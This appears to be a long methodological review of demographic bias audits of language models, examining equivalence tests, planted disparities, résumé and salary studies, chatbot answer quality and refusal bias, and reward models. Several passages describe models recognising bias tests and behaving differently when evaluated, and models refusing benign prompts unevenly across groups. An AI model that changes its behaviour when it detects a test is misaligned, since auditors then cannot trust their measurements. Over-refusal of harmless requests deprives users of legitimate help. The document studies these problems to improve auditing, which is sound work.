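Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. About 30,000 made up the main audit, and the rest were follow-up checks. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked files in sets of four, with ties allowed. In "transparent" sets, the four files were identical except for the names. In "disguised" sets, the files also differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

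The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in every format and domain. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The main test, chosen in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in disguised rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. Black applicants were also an odd choice for this test, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

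The ratings also show a pattern that is lost in the summary "None of 36 survived correction". The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending gap has a p-value of about 0.002, just above the cut-off of 0.0014 for the smallest of 36 p-values. A small rating advantage for Black applicants in both domains seems more likely than no gap.

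### What the equivalence tests establish

Vohra and Ravikiran set a margin of 0.090 points for ratings, the gap that Lukk found for Black claimants, and 0.067 positions for rankings, the gap for Asian claimants. Both margins are strict by convention, at roughly 0.07 and 0.06 standard deviations, but gaps this small can still matter for some uses. For the employer in the earlier example who interviews only the top-scoring 5%, a gap equal to the rating margin would produce an impact ratio of about 0.87.

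The first hiring rankings were inconclusive because the 90% interval extended to 0.174 positions. After seeing that estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran collected another 12,000 ranked applications. With these included, the gap was 0.008 positions and the result passed the equivalence test (p = 0.013). The table applies their margins to the gaps between Black and White applicants. Positive numbers mean the gap favoured Black applicants. Some of the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors or 95% intervals.

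| Measure | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.047 points | 0.009 to 0.084 | 0.090 | Equivalent, probably with a small gap |
| Lending, rating | 0.045 points | 0.021 to 0.069 | 0.090 | Equivalent, probably with a small gap |
| Triage, rating | 0.003 points | −0.012 to 0.018 | 0.090 | Equivalent |
| Hiring, ranking (first data) | 0.03 positions | −0.12 to 0.17 | 0.067 | Inconclusive |
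| Hiring, ranking (all data) | 0.008 positions | −0.036 to 0.052 | 0.067 | Equivalent |
| Lending, ranking | Not significant | 0.077 either side of the estimate | 0.067 | Inconclusive |
| Triage, ranking | Not significant | 0.137 either side of the estimate | 0.067 | Inconclusive |

The largest ranking penalty inside the interval for the hiring data is about 0.036 positions, not the 0.052 that Vohra and Ravikiran give as the bound. Their figure is the other end of the interval, which is farther from zero and favours Black applicants.

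They do not claim equivalence for rankings in lending and triage, where the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, because the intervals are too wide for any result to have passed the equivalence test.

Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected more data after an inconclusive result, which can raise the risk of a false claim. The problem looks minor here because the new data would have passed the equivalence test by themselves. The gap in the new data was 0.005 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.045 to 0.055 and an equivalence-test p-value of about 0.02.

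The choice of margin matters more. Vohra and Ravikiran say they fixed both margins beforehand, but they introduce the margins with the follow-up checks, so it is unclear whether they chose them before seeing the main results. The rating test passed narrowly. If they had instead used the Hispanic gaps from Lukk's study as margins (0.06 points and 0.044 positions), neither hiring result would have passed.

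The claim of equivalence in hiring is also narrower than it may sound. Vohra and Ravikiran report the ranking test only for Black and White applicants, although Asian claimants were the group that fell behind in Lukk's rankings. Their interval does not account for differences between individual names. They also average the results over five models, while an employer would probably use only one. GPT-5.6 Terra rated Black applicants 0.07 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval up to 0.13, about twice the margin, so a company using that model could not cite the pooled result as evidence of parity.

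The tests also don't show that the rating gap is smaller in hiring than in charitable aid. The margin is based on Lukk's estimate of 0.09 as if it were exact, but the interval around that estimate went down to 0.05, close to the hiring estimate of 0.047. The two estimates differ by about 0.04 points, which chance could easily explain (p is about 0.19). The same small advantage for Black applicants in both settings would fit the data well.

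Vohra and Ravikiran set no equivalence margin for yes-or-no hiring decisions. The models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Readers who accept a gap of up to one percentage point can call this equivalence, at least for the 12 hiring profiles in the audit.

### Checking that an audit can find a gap

A narrow interval around zero means the audit is unlikely to have missed a gap by chance, but the audit could still be faulty. If a programming error dropped the names from the prompts or mixed up the groups in the analysis, the result would also be close to zero, and collecting more data would only make the interval narrower.

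Auditors can check for some of these errors with a planted disparity, a gap of known size that they put into the data themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, which is good evidence that the analysis measures what it should. But only the two larger gaps could be distinguished from zero, and the disputed ranking gap, 0.067 positions, is closer in size to the two smaller ones. Vohra and Ravikiran accept this and rely mainly on the equivalence tests. The planted gaps were also in triage, whereas the claim of equivalence in ranking concerns hiring, for which the audit had far more data.

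Planting a gap in the rankings cannot show whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. If a model did not associate a name with a race, it could treat all the names alike and still discriminate against applicants whose race was clearer. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure what their models inferred from the names, and they list this as a limitation.

They also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Reproducing the known gaps would have been strong evidence that their methods could detect such gaps. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones (95% interval from 0.173 lower to 0.044 higher), and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher (from 0.133 lower to 0.544 higher). Both estimates are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero, so the replication is inconclusive.

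The opposite check tests whether an audit reports a gap in a comparison where none exists. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a résumé audit that uses tolerance thresholds to rate each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". In its example, even the neutral baseline, which had no added demographic signal, received a borderline result. An auditor who saw the same result for a demographic group would have little reason to attribute it to the group's label.

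### When models recognise the test

An audit can also miss a gap because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Four identical applications under four names look like a bias test, and a model that detects the test may show less bias than it would with real applicants.

Lukk's money-dividing task shows how much this could matter. When the requests differed only in names that signalled different races, the median model split the money equally in every set. Such a model's awards would pass an equivalence test with any margin. When the requests also described different situations, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of sets. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. Some of this increase may be due to chance. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, which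 random variation tends to raise, and awards vary more when the requests differ.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits: the models may have recognised the prompts as an evaluation, the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training data, or the equal splits may have been correct, since identical requests deserve equal amounts. When requests differed only in the cause of the person's need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem, the median model split the money equally 3% of the time. This suggests that the equal splits were specific to race and sex, but the cause of someone's need is also a more plausible reason than race or sex to give them a different amount.

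Vohra and Ravikiran also tested sets of four files that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models tied all four files in every one of these sets, just as they did when only the racial signal of the names differed. They may therefore tie any files with the same relevant content, with no special response to race. However, when asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models called 89% of both kinds of set a fairness or bias test. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the models tied the files because they recognised a test or because they noticed that the relevant content was identical.

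How an auditor asks about recognition also affects the answer. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose a test of fairness for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of similar sets that contained no demographic comparison, so their answers probably reflected the options on the list. When they described the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 2% of the disguised sets and for none of the single files.

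The transparent rankings in this audit therefore provide almost no evidence about parity. The ratings, yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings are better evidence, because the models rarely volunteered that those were tests. But a model's later statements are an imperfect guide to what influenced its decision, so an auditor cannot completely rule out that it recognized the test.

### List position and uneven applications

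In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap was 0.049 standard deviations. The data suggest that listing order matters at least about as much as demographic group, but they do not show that it matters more, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

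This did not distort the comparison between groups, because each race appeared equally often in each position. An employer's list may not be balanced this way. If it is alphabetical, for example, and one group's surnames tend to come earlier, a model that does not respond to race could still favour that group.

A gap can also appear when one group's names are put on weaker applications. This happened to the Black names through a scheduling mistake when Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the hiring audit with reworded instructions. Under one version, the models gave Black applicants an average of 3.01 and White applicants 3.43, which looked like a large penalty that depended on the wording. The same two sets of applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instructions. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the rewording changed the gap by only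 −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.06).

### The AgentFairBench results

Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from the benchmark in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), and they describe its one-model pilot as having found no disparity. Morla and colleagues have since extended the pilot to four models and 7,909 decisions, with names that signal White, Black or Hispanic men and women.

An early draft of their paper reported a substantial disparity. For each profile, they measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores, which was about 2.4 times the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt. They later realised that this comparison was unfair, because six random scores nearly always spread further than two. With normally distributed noise, the ratio averages 2.25 even if the names have no effect, so the early result was almost entirely an artefact.

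The extended study ran 34 tests of whether the groups' average scores differed by more than chance would explain, covering different models, domains and prompt styles. Four were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, all in hiring. In each, White men's names had the lowest average, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. One Claude Sonnet test also failed the four-fifths rule, with selection rates of 50.0% for White men and 64.6% for Black women, but this result came from only 24 profiles.

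The tests show that the names made a difference in those four cases, but they don't establish which group the models disfavour. Morla and colleagues point out that picking the lowest of six groups afterwards has no error control. In a fifth test, which narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest and the spread was larger, at 4.5 points.

The four differences became significant only after the researchers doubled the number of hiring profiles from 12 to 24. Treating the earlier results as evidence of parity would have been wrong for at least some of these models.

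The four significant tests support the conclusion that the groups were treated differently, but the other 30 are inconclusive because the study has no equivalence margin. Morla and colleagues argue that their results for lending and triage are good evidence against large effects. For the cells with three runs per prompt, they calculated 92% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise between runs, but only 48% for an effect of 0.5. Confidence intervals for the gaps would let readers judge directly whether the data rule out large effects.

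They also tested the benchmark on a simulated model that subtracted 25 points from every Black woman's score, and the benchmark detected the penalty. This is a sensible test of the software, but the planted gap was more than nine times as large as the largest of the four significant gaps. Detecting it is little evidence that the benchmark could find a gap of two points.

### Fourteen models screening résumés

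Gao, Jiang and Yan (June 2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used far more data. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in a pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. They used McNemar's test and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings, because each posting supplied four pairs.

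GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave yes decisions to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). Nine of the other 13 models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The results for two of those nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The intervals for the remaining four models included zero.

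The study clearly supports the conclusion that GPT-3.5-turbo and the seven newer models whose gaps remained significant after correction treat groups differently. Gao and colleagues call the four non-significant gaps "null" and suggest that improvements in training have moved OpenAI's models toward "neutrality". This wording goes further than their analysis, because they set no margin and ran no equivalence test.

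Their data nevertheless support a claim of parity for those four models. In a paired comparison, the standard error depends mainly on how many pairs received different decisions. Among the newer models, that number ranged from 547 to 3,643, which gives standard errors of about 0.10 to 0.25 points. If a gap is not significant with a standard error in this range, its 90% interval must lie within about 0.9 points of zero. All four models would therefore pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin. GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black names by 0.14 points, and the smallest margin it could pass is between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

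Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models that lost significance, favoured Black names by 0.37 points (p = 0.041), so its 90% interval ends at roughly 0.7 points. With a one-point margin, it too would count as equivalent. A reader who looked only at the uncorrected tests would call Gemini biased and GPT-5.4-mini neutral, even though their estimates differ by less than a quarter of a point.

The claim about a trend in OpenAI's models has a similar weakness. The gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to 0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. The first change is far too large to be due to chance. Showing that GPT-5.4-mini is closer to parity than GPT-4o-mini would require testing the difference between their gaps, because a significant gap in one model and a non-significant gap in the other do not establish a change.

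Claude 3 Haiku was one of the four models without a significant racial gap, but its rate of yes decisions was 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men, the largest gap by race or sex in the study. Ten of the 12 newer models with complete data on sex significantly favoured women.

### Salary estimates for matched résumés

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked models for salaries and found a gap in the other direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a suitable salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

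In all ten combinations of model and role, men's average salary was higher than women's, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. The direction of the difference stayed the same in 48 variations of the analysis. The data strongly support the conclusion that salaries differed by gender.

Keita and colleagues set no equivalence margin, though they mention that EU law requires a joint pay assessment for some unexplained pay gaps of 5% or more. With a 5% margin, all ten gaps would count as equivalent despite being different from zero, since the widest 90% interval ends at about 3.6%. With a 1% margin, none would count as equivalent. Many employees would consider a permanent 2% pay gap worth correcting, so a 5% margin would be hard to defend as a definition of equal treatment.

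This audit changed the descriptions of candidates as well as their names, titles and pronouns, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, varying the names, titles and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. With the descriptions held fixed, male names, titles and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, by $911 to $1,731.

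GPT-4o-mini, as an ordinary recruiter, was not one of those four. Male names, titles and pronouns lowered its estimates by $329, with a 95% interval from −$690 to $20. Keita and colleagues report "no statistically significant evidence" of an effect in that configuration, which is more careful than calling the effect null. The lower end of the 90% interval is roughly −$630, or 0.8% of the average salary, so this result would pass an equivalence test with a 1% margin.

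In an even smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés, the gap from names and pronouns alone was $63, with an interval from −$563 to $729. The paper describes this interval as too wide to rule out a gap like those in the main study. That may be too cautious, since the interval ends just below the model's two main gaps of $756 and $899. But with only eight résumés, the interval is probably too narrow, so it is safer to call the result inconclusive.

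A count of significant results can mislead, as the comparisons by race show. With the ordinary recruiter role, 17 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-4o-mini and none were for Llama. But Llama's salary gap between men and women varied more than three times as much from one résumé to the next as GPT-4o-mini's did, which suggests that Llama's estimates were much noisier and that the same racial gap would be harder to detect. The difference in counts therefore does not mean that Llama treated the racial groups more equally.

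Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues both tested DeepSeek models, though not necessarily the same version. In the résumé-screening study, DeepSeek's rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for women than for men. In the salary study, male names, titles and pronouns raised DeepSeek's estimate by $1,208 when it was given the role of an ordinary recruiter. An employer using such a model for both tasks might interview slightly more women and offer them slightly less money.

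## What studies of chatbot answers and refusals have shown

A chatbot's answers have to be rated before they can be compared between groups, while a hiring model's yes-or-no decisions can simply be counted. The best-known comparison of chatbot answers is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI published in October 2024. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats, so the researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new answers to it under different stored names. They used 30 common US names to compare men and women, and 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. The study covered 1.1 million prompts and six OpenAI models, and GPT-4o rated the answers.

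### The claim of equal quality

OpenAI announced that the study had found "no difference in overall response quality". This finding is based on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100,000 random prompts. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Average scores for men's and women's names differed by less than 0.1% on every criterion, and those for racial groups by at most 0.15%. Eloundou and colleagues say these differences are not statistically significant, but their text gives no confidence intervals or equivalence margin.

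The sample is large enough to limit how wide the missing intervals could be. On a five-point scale, the estimated gaps in average score are at most about 0.005 points for gender and 0.0075 for race. Scores between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so with 100,000 answers per group, a 90% interval extends at most about 0.015 points either side of the estimate. Every gap is therefore smaller than about 0.02 points, and GPT-4o-mini would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. OpenAI could have claimed equivalence within a stated margin, which its data support much better than "no difference".

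A gap that affects only a few chats may barely change an average over random chats. If a woman's name lowered the quality of an answer by half a point in one chat in a hundred, perhaps in requests for career advice, the overall average would fall by only 0.005 points. The researchers sorted about a third of prompts into 66 tasks, but they report quality results only for all chats together.

Answers also differed in style. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, one given to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's name. It judged the answer for the woman's name to use simpler language 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and the answer for the man's name to give more context 51.4% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Some users prefer simpler answers, so the answers could still be equal in quality, but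 these results rule out the broader claim that names make no difference.

### The claim that harm is rare

OpenAI also says in its announcement that differences between names reflected harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases. Here, unlike in its claim about quality, OpenAI is reporting a disparity that the researchers did detect and arguing that it is small.

One of their examples is the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". With the name Anthony, ChatGPT nearly always suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering. With the name Ashley, it suggested early childhood education about half the time. (When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared.)

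To measure such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o compare two answers to the same prompt without showing it which name went with which answer. The model judged whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, from doing the reverse, or from neither. The researchers then subtracted the share of pairs that went against the stereotype from the share that matched it. This removes chance differences, because a chatbot that ignored names would produce both kinds of pair equally often.

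On random English prompts, the resulting rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Across tasks, GPT-4o-mini produced about ten times as many pairs that matched the stereotype as pairs that went against it, so names clearly had an effect. Calling the effect negligible requires a margin, which OpenAI did not state. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 stereotyped differences per million chats in which ChatGPT knows the user's name. OpenAI acknowledges that rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate.

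The rate also depends on how ChatGPT gets the name. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when the user had entered it in a profile.

### Errors by the rater

All these results depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check its stereotype ratings, the researchers had people rate about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. They also tried other models as raters, including Llama 3.1 405B. In the table, "same direction" is how often the model and the average human rater agreed on which way a stereotype ran.

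| Comparison | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: same direction | Llama: correlation with people | Llama: same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that raters from other model families did not agree with people substantially better. This fits most of the table, but in the Hispanic comparison Llama's correlation was twice as high. The researchers also caution that agreement on direction means little when a pair is close to neutral.

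If a rater misses harmful stereotypes, the measured gap between groups can be smaller than the true one. For example, if GPT-4o overlooked half of all harmful stereotypes at random, a measured rate of 0.1% would correspond to a true rate of 0.2%. The low rates for race, especially those for Hispanic names, are therefore weaker evidence than the low rates for gender.

A rater can also create a gap. In an early version of the study, the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received each answer, and it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled the swapped pair harmful too. Hiding the groups reduced this problem, but GPT-4o may still label differences as harmful when people find them harmless. For example, its harmful-stereotype ratings for race were generally low, but restaurant recommendations were an exception because ChatGPT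 might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian name.

The study checked GPT-4o's ratings against human raters for stereotypes and two features of style, but not for quality. The narrow interval around the quality gap therefore applies to GPT-4o's scores, and the study does not show how closely those scores match what users would think. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also come from the same developer and may miss the same problems, such as condescension in an answer.

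### Refusing to write harmful content

Refusals are easier to classify than answer quality, but an auditor still has to decide what equal treatment would look like, because a refusal can either deny a user help with a harmless request or protect a group from being insulted.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied refusals. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group does not deserve education, and filled in each template with each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent all 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using Gemini with two safety settings. They classified each response as a refusal, a partial refusal (such as compliance with a disclaimer) or compliance.

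For each model and attribute, Khorramrouz and Levy used a chi-square test, which checks whether the mix of responses differs between groups by more than chance would explain. Of the 16 tests, 15 were significant. The exception was GPT-4o on gender, which they call the only combination that "does not show any refusal bias". Models generally refused more often when the target was a marginalised group. Among religions, for example, every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists.

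Their text gives a p-value of 0.087 for that exception, but their appendix gives 0.209, and only the appendix value matches the reported test statistic. Neither value is significant, but that is not evidence of parity. The next table shows the results for gender. Cramér's V, calculated here from their statistics, measures how strongly the response depends on the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Model | Chi-square | p-value | Cramér's V | Templates the model refused for all five genders |
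|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 0.209 | 0.04 | 644 |
| Gemini, filter off | 293.3 | < 0.001 | 0.19 | 494 |
| Gemini, filter on | 621.7 | < 0.001 | 0.28 | 515 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 867.5 | < 0.001 | 0.33 | 301 |

GPT-4o's responses clearly depended less on gender than the other models' did. It is harder to tell whether its refusal rates were equivalent across genders, because Khorramrouz and Levy do not report a refusal rate for each gender. However, GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates whichever gender they named, so changing the gender could have changed the outcome for at most 156. In a paired comparison of two genders, a 90% confidence interval would therefore extend at most 2.6 percentage points either side of the observed gap in refusal rates.

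The largest gap between any two genders could be anywhere from zero to about 6.5 points, the maximum consistent with the chi-square statistic. GPT-4o would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin if that gap was below about 2.4 points, but would fail if it was six points. The published figures are not enough to determine whether it would pass, but the researchers' data could be.

The chi-square test could also have missed a real gap, because it doesn't account for every group appearing in the same templates. If GPT-4o refused 88% of templates for transgender women and 85% for men, with 32 refused only for transgender women and 8 only for men, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.08. McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, would give about 0.0002.

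Among the requests that GPT-4o refused for all five genders, the length of the refusal differed significantly between genders. This difference may not matter much, but it means the claim "does not show any refusal bias" holds at most for the decision to refuse.

Classification errors limit what the study can show about partial refusals. A keyword filter caught most of the full refusals, and each model then classified the rest of its own responses. When checked against human labels on 500 responses, this method had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 98% for full refusals, but only about 53% to 56% for compliance and partial refusals.

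### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models on harmless and toxic prompts and concluded that protection of demographic groups is "highly uneven". Most of their evidence comes from ToxiGen, a benchmark of about 251,000 statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic.

These statements differ from group to group, unlike Khorramrouz and Levy's templates. A group with a larger share of toxic statements will have a higher refusal rate even if a model treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if its share of toxic prompts matched the whole benchmark's. They report that the observed and adjusted rates differed by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model, but the largest difference for Teuken in their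 table is 0.88.

It would be easy to read these figures as gaps between groups, but they measure the size of the correction. If $q_C$ is the share of a group's prompts that are toxic and $q$ is the share in the whole benchmark, the correction is

$$\Delta_C = (q_C - q)\,(r_{\text{toxic}} - r_{\text{benign}}),$$

where the two $r$ terms are the model's refusal rates for toxic and benign prompts about that group. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the benign ones, and 53% of the group's prompts are toxic, compared with 50% overall. The correction is 0.03 × 40, or 1.2 points. For a group with the average share of toxic prompts, the correction is zero, however differently the model treats that group. So "highly uneven" does not follow from these figures, and it would not follow even if they were larger.

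Some of the paper's direct comparisons between groups do support the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts. With nearly 10,000 benign prompts about Jewish people, this 7.7-point gap is well beyond a five-point margin. Some of the gap may come from what the statements were about, because adjusting for the share of toxic prompts does not make the benign ones comparable across groups.

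Rates of harmful answers varied much less between groups. For all but three of the models, the highest and lowest rates among the 13 groups were no more than 0.6 percentage points apart. If the prompts are independent, those models would pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin. The ratios between groups can still be large. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.20% of toxic prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a ratio of five to one but a difference of only 0.16 points.

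Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less than they protect other groups. Their clearest case is Airavata, an Indian model that gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 2.6% of those about Asian people. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but Airavata is the only model for which a disability group clearly had the highest rate. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two disability groups had the lowest rates of the 13 groups.

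Changing the rater shifts the measured rate of harmful answers by more than most of these gaps. Llama-3.1-8B was rated as giving harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts when Llama-3.3-70B was the rater, and to 1.12% when Qwen2.5-32B was. That difference of about one percentage point is six times the gap between women and Muslims. The measured rate of refusals of benign prompts was nearly the same with both raters, at 8.61% and 8.71%, so the evidence about refusals is much stronger.

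To check which rater was more accurate, one of the researchers examined 50 cases in which the two disagreed, and reported siding with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. These counts cannot both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one rater in each case, so they can't total more than 50.

On another benchmark, five models gave no harmful answers to 655 toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas report this as 0.00% plus or minus 0.00, but by the 3/n rule, each model's true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

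### Stated identity and dialect

A chatbot may learn a user's race because the user states it, or infer it from how the user writes. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared these signals by asking two open models to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia. In one set of prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in another, the instruction was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singaporean English or standard American English. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so the refusal results are for the other, Gemma-3-12B.

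When users stated their race, Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a Black user than a White one. Its behaviour varied between profiles on only 706 of the prompts, so a 90% interval extends at most about two points either side of this estimate, and the gap is therefore larger than five points.

When dialect signalled race, the estimated gap between AAVE and standard English was only 0.6 points. Nearly all refusals were "soft" ones, such as requests for the full prompt. Gemma gave 116 soft refusals to the AAVE instruction and 95 to the standard one, a difference of about 0.9 points with a 90% interval from −0.1 to 2.0 at its widest. Gemma would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin if the auditor signalled race by dialect, but fail it if the user stated their race.

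The tone of the answers changed too. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer expressed a negative view of its subject, and compared it with the original Wikipedia text. Across both models, answers to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers to users who said they were White. Answers to the AAVE instruction were 0.006 more negative than answers to standard English. An auditor who found parity or a small advantage under one signal therefore could not assume the same under the other. Tonneau and colleagues found similar reversals in legal advice.

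Haq and Saldías suggest that dialect speakers may face a "more hostile information landscape". A shift of about 0.01 seems too small to support this claim without a reason to think a difference of that size matters. The comparison also leaves out refused prompts, which were probably among the most sensitive.

They attribute the refusals to safety filters that react to explicit mentions of race. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals, and users who said they were White received more of those than any other group. Most of the 7.5-point gap may therefore reflect confusion about the task. The study also used only one sentence for each dialect, so it cannot separate the effect of AAVE from the effect of that sentence's wording.

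### How developers report bias tests

OpenAI said in 2024 that its name study had become part of its standard evaluations. Developers now usually publish the results of such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The standard safety evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, include bias, user wellbeing and compliance with the company's usage policy. The executive summary calls their results "mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5".

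That wording compares a new model with an older one, which is useful for tracking progress but cannot establish that the new model treats groups alike. A system card would have to compare the groups within one model and report confidence intervals and an equivalence margin to establish that.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In a later card, Anthropic reported signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Those audits were not specifically about demographic bias, but a benchmark of insults about 13 groups is probably at least as easy to recognise as a test. Replaying ordinary users' messages, as OpenAI did, makes a test harder to distinguish from normal use.

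## What studies of preference training have shown

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, and unequal treatment of users can begin in that training. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. A developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

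Most reward models learn from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)]}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change them.

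A claim that preference training treats groups alike could mean that a reward model's scores match each group's opinions equally well, that training improves a model equally for each group, or that the same answer gets the same score whoever asks. Even if a reward model's scores don't depend on who is asking, they will still match some groups' opinions better than others'.

### Agreement with each group's opinions

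Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 overlapping groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income and religion. The opinions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to 493 multiple-choice survey questions. Yang had each reward model score every possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages that could be compared with the group's actual answers. The alignment between a model and a group is

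$$A = \text{average over questions of } \left(1 - \frac{W}{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of choices and $W$ is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to make the two distributions match. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

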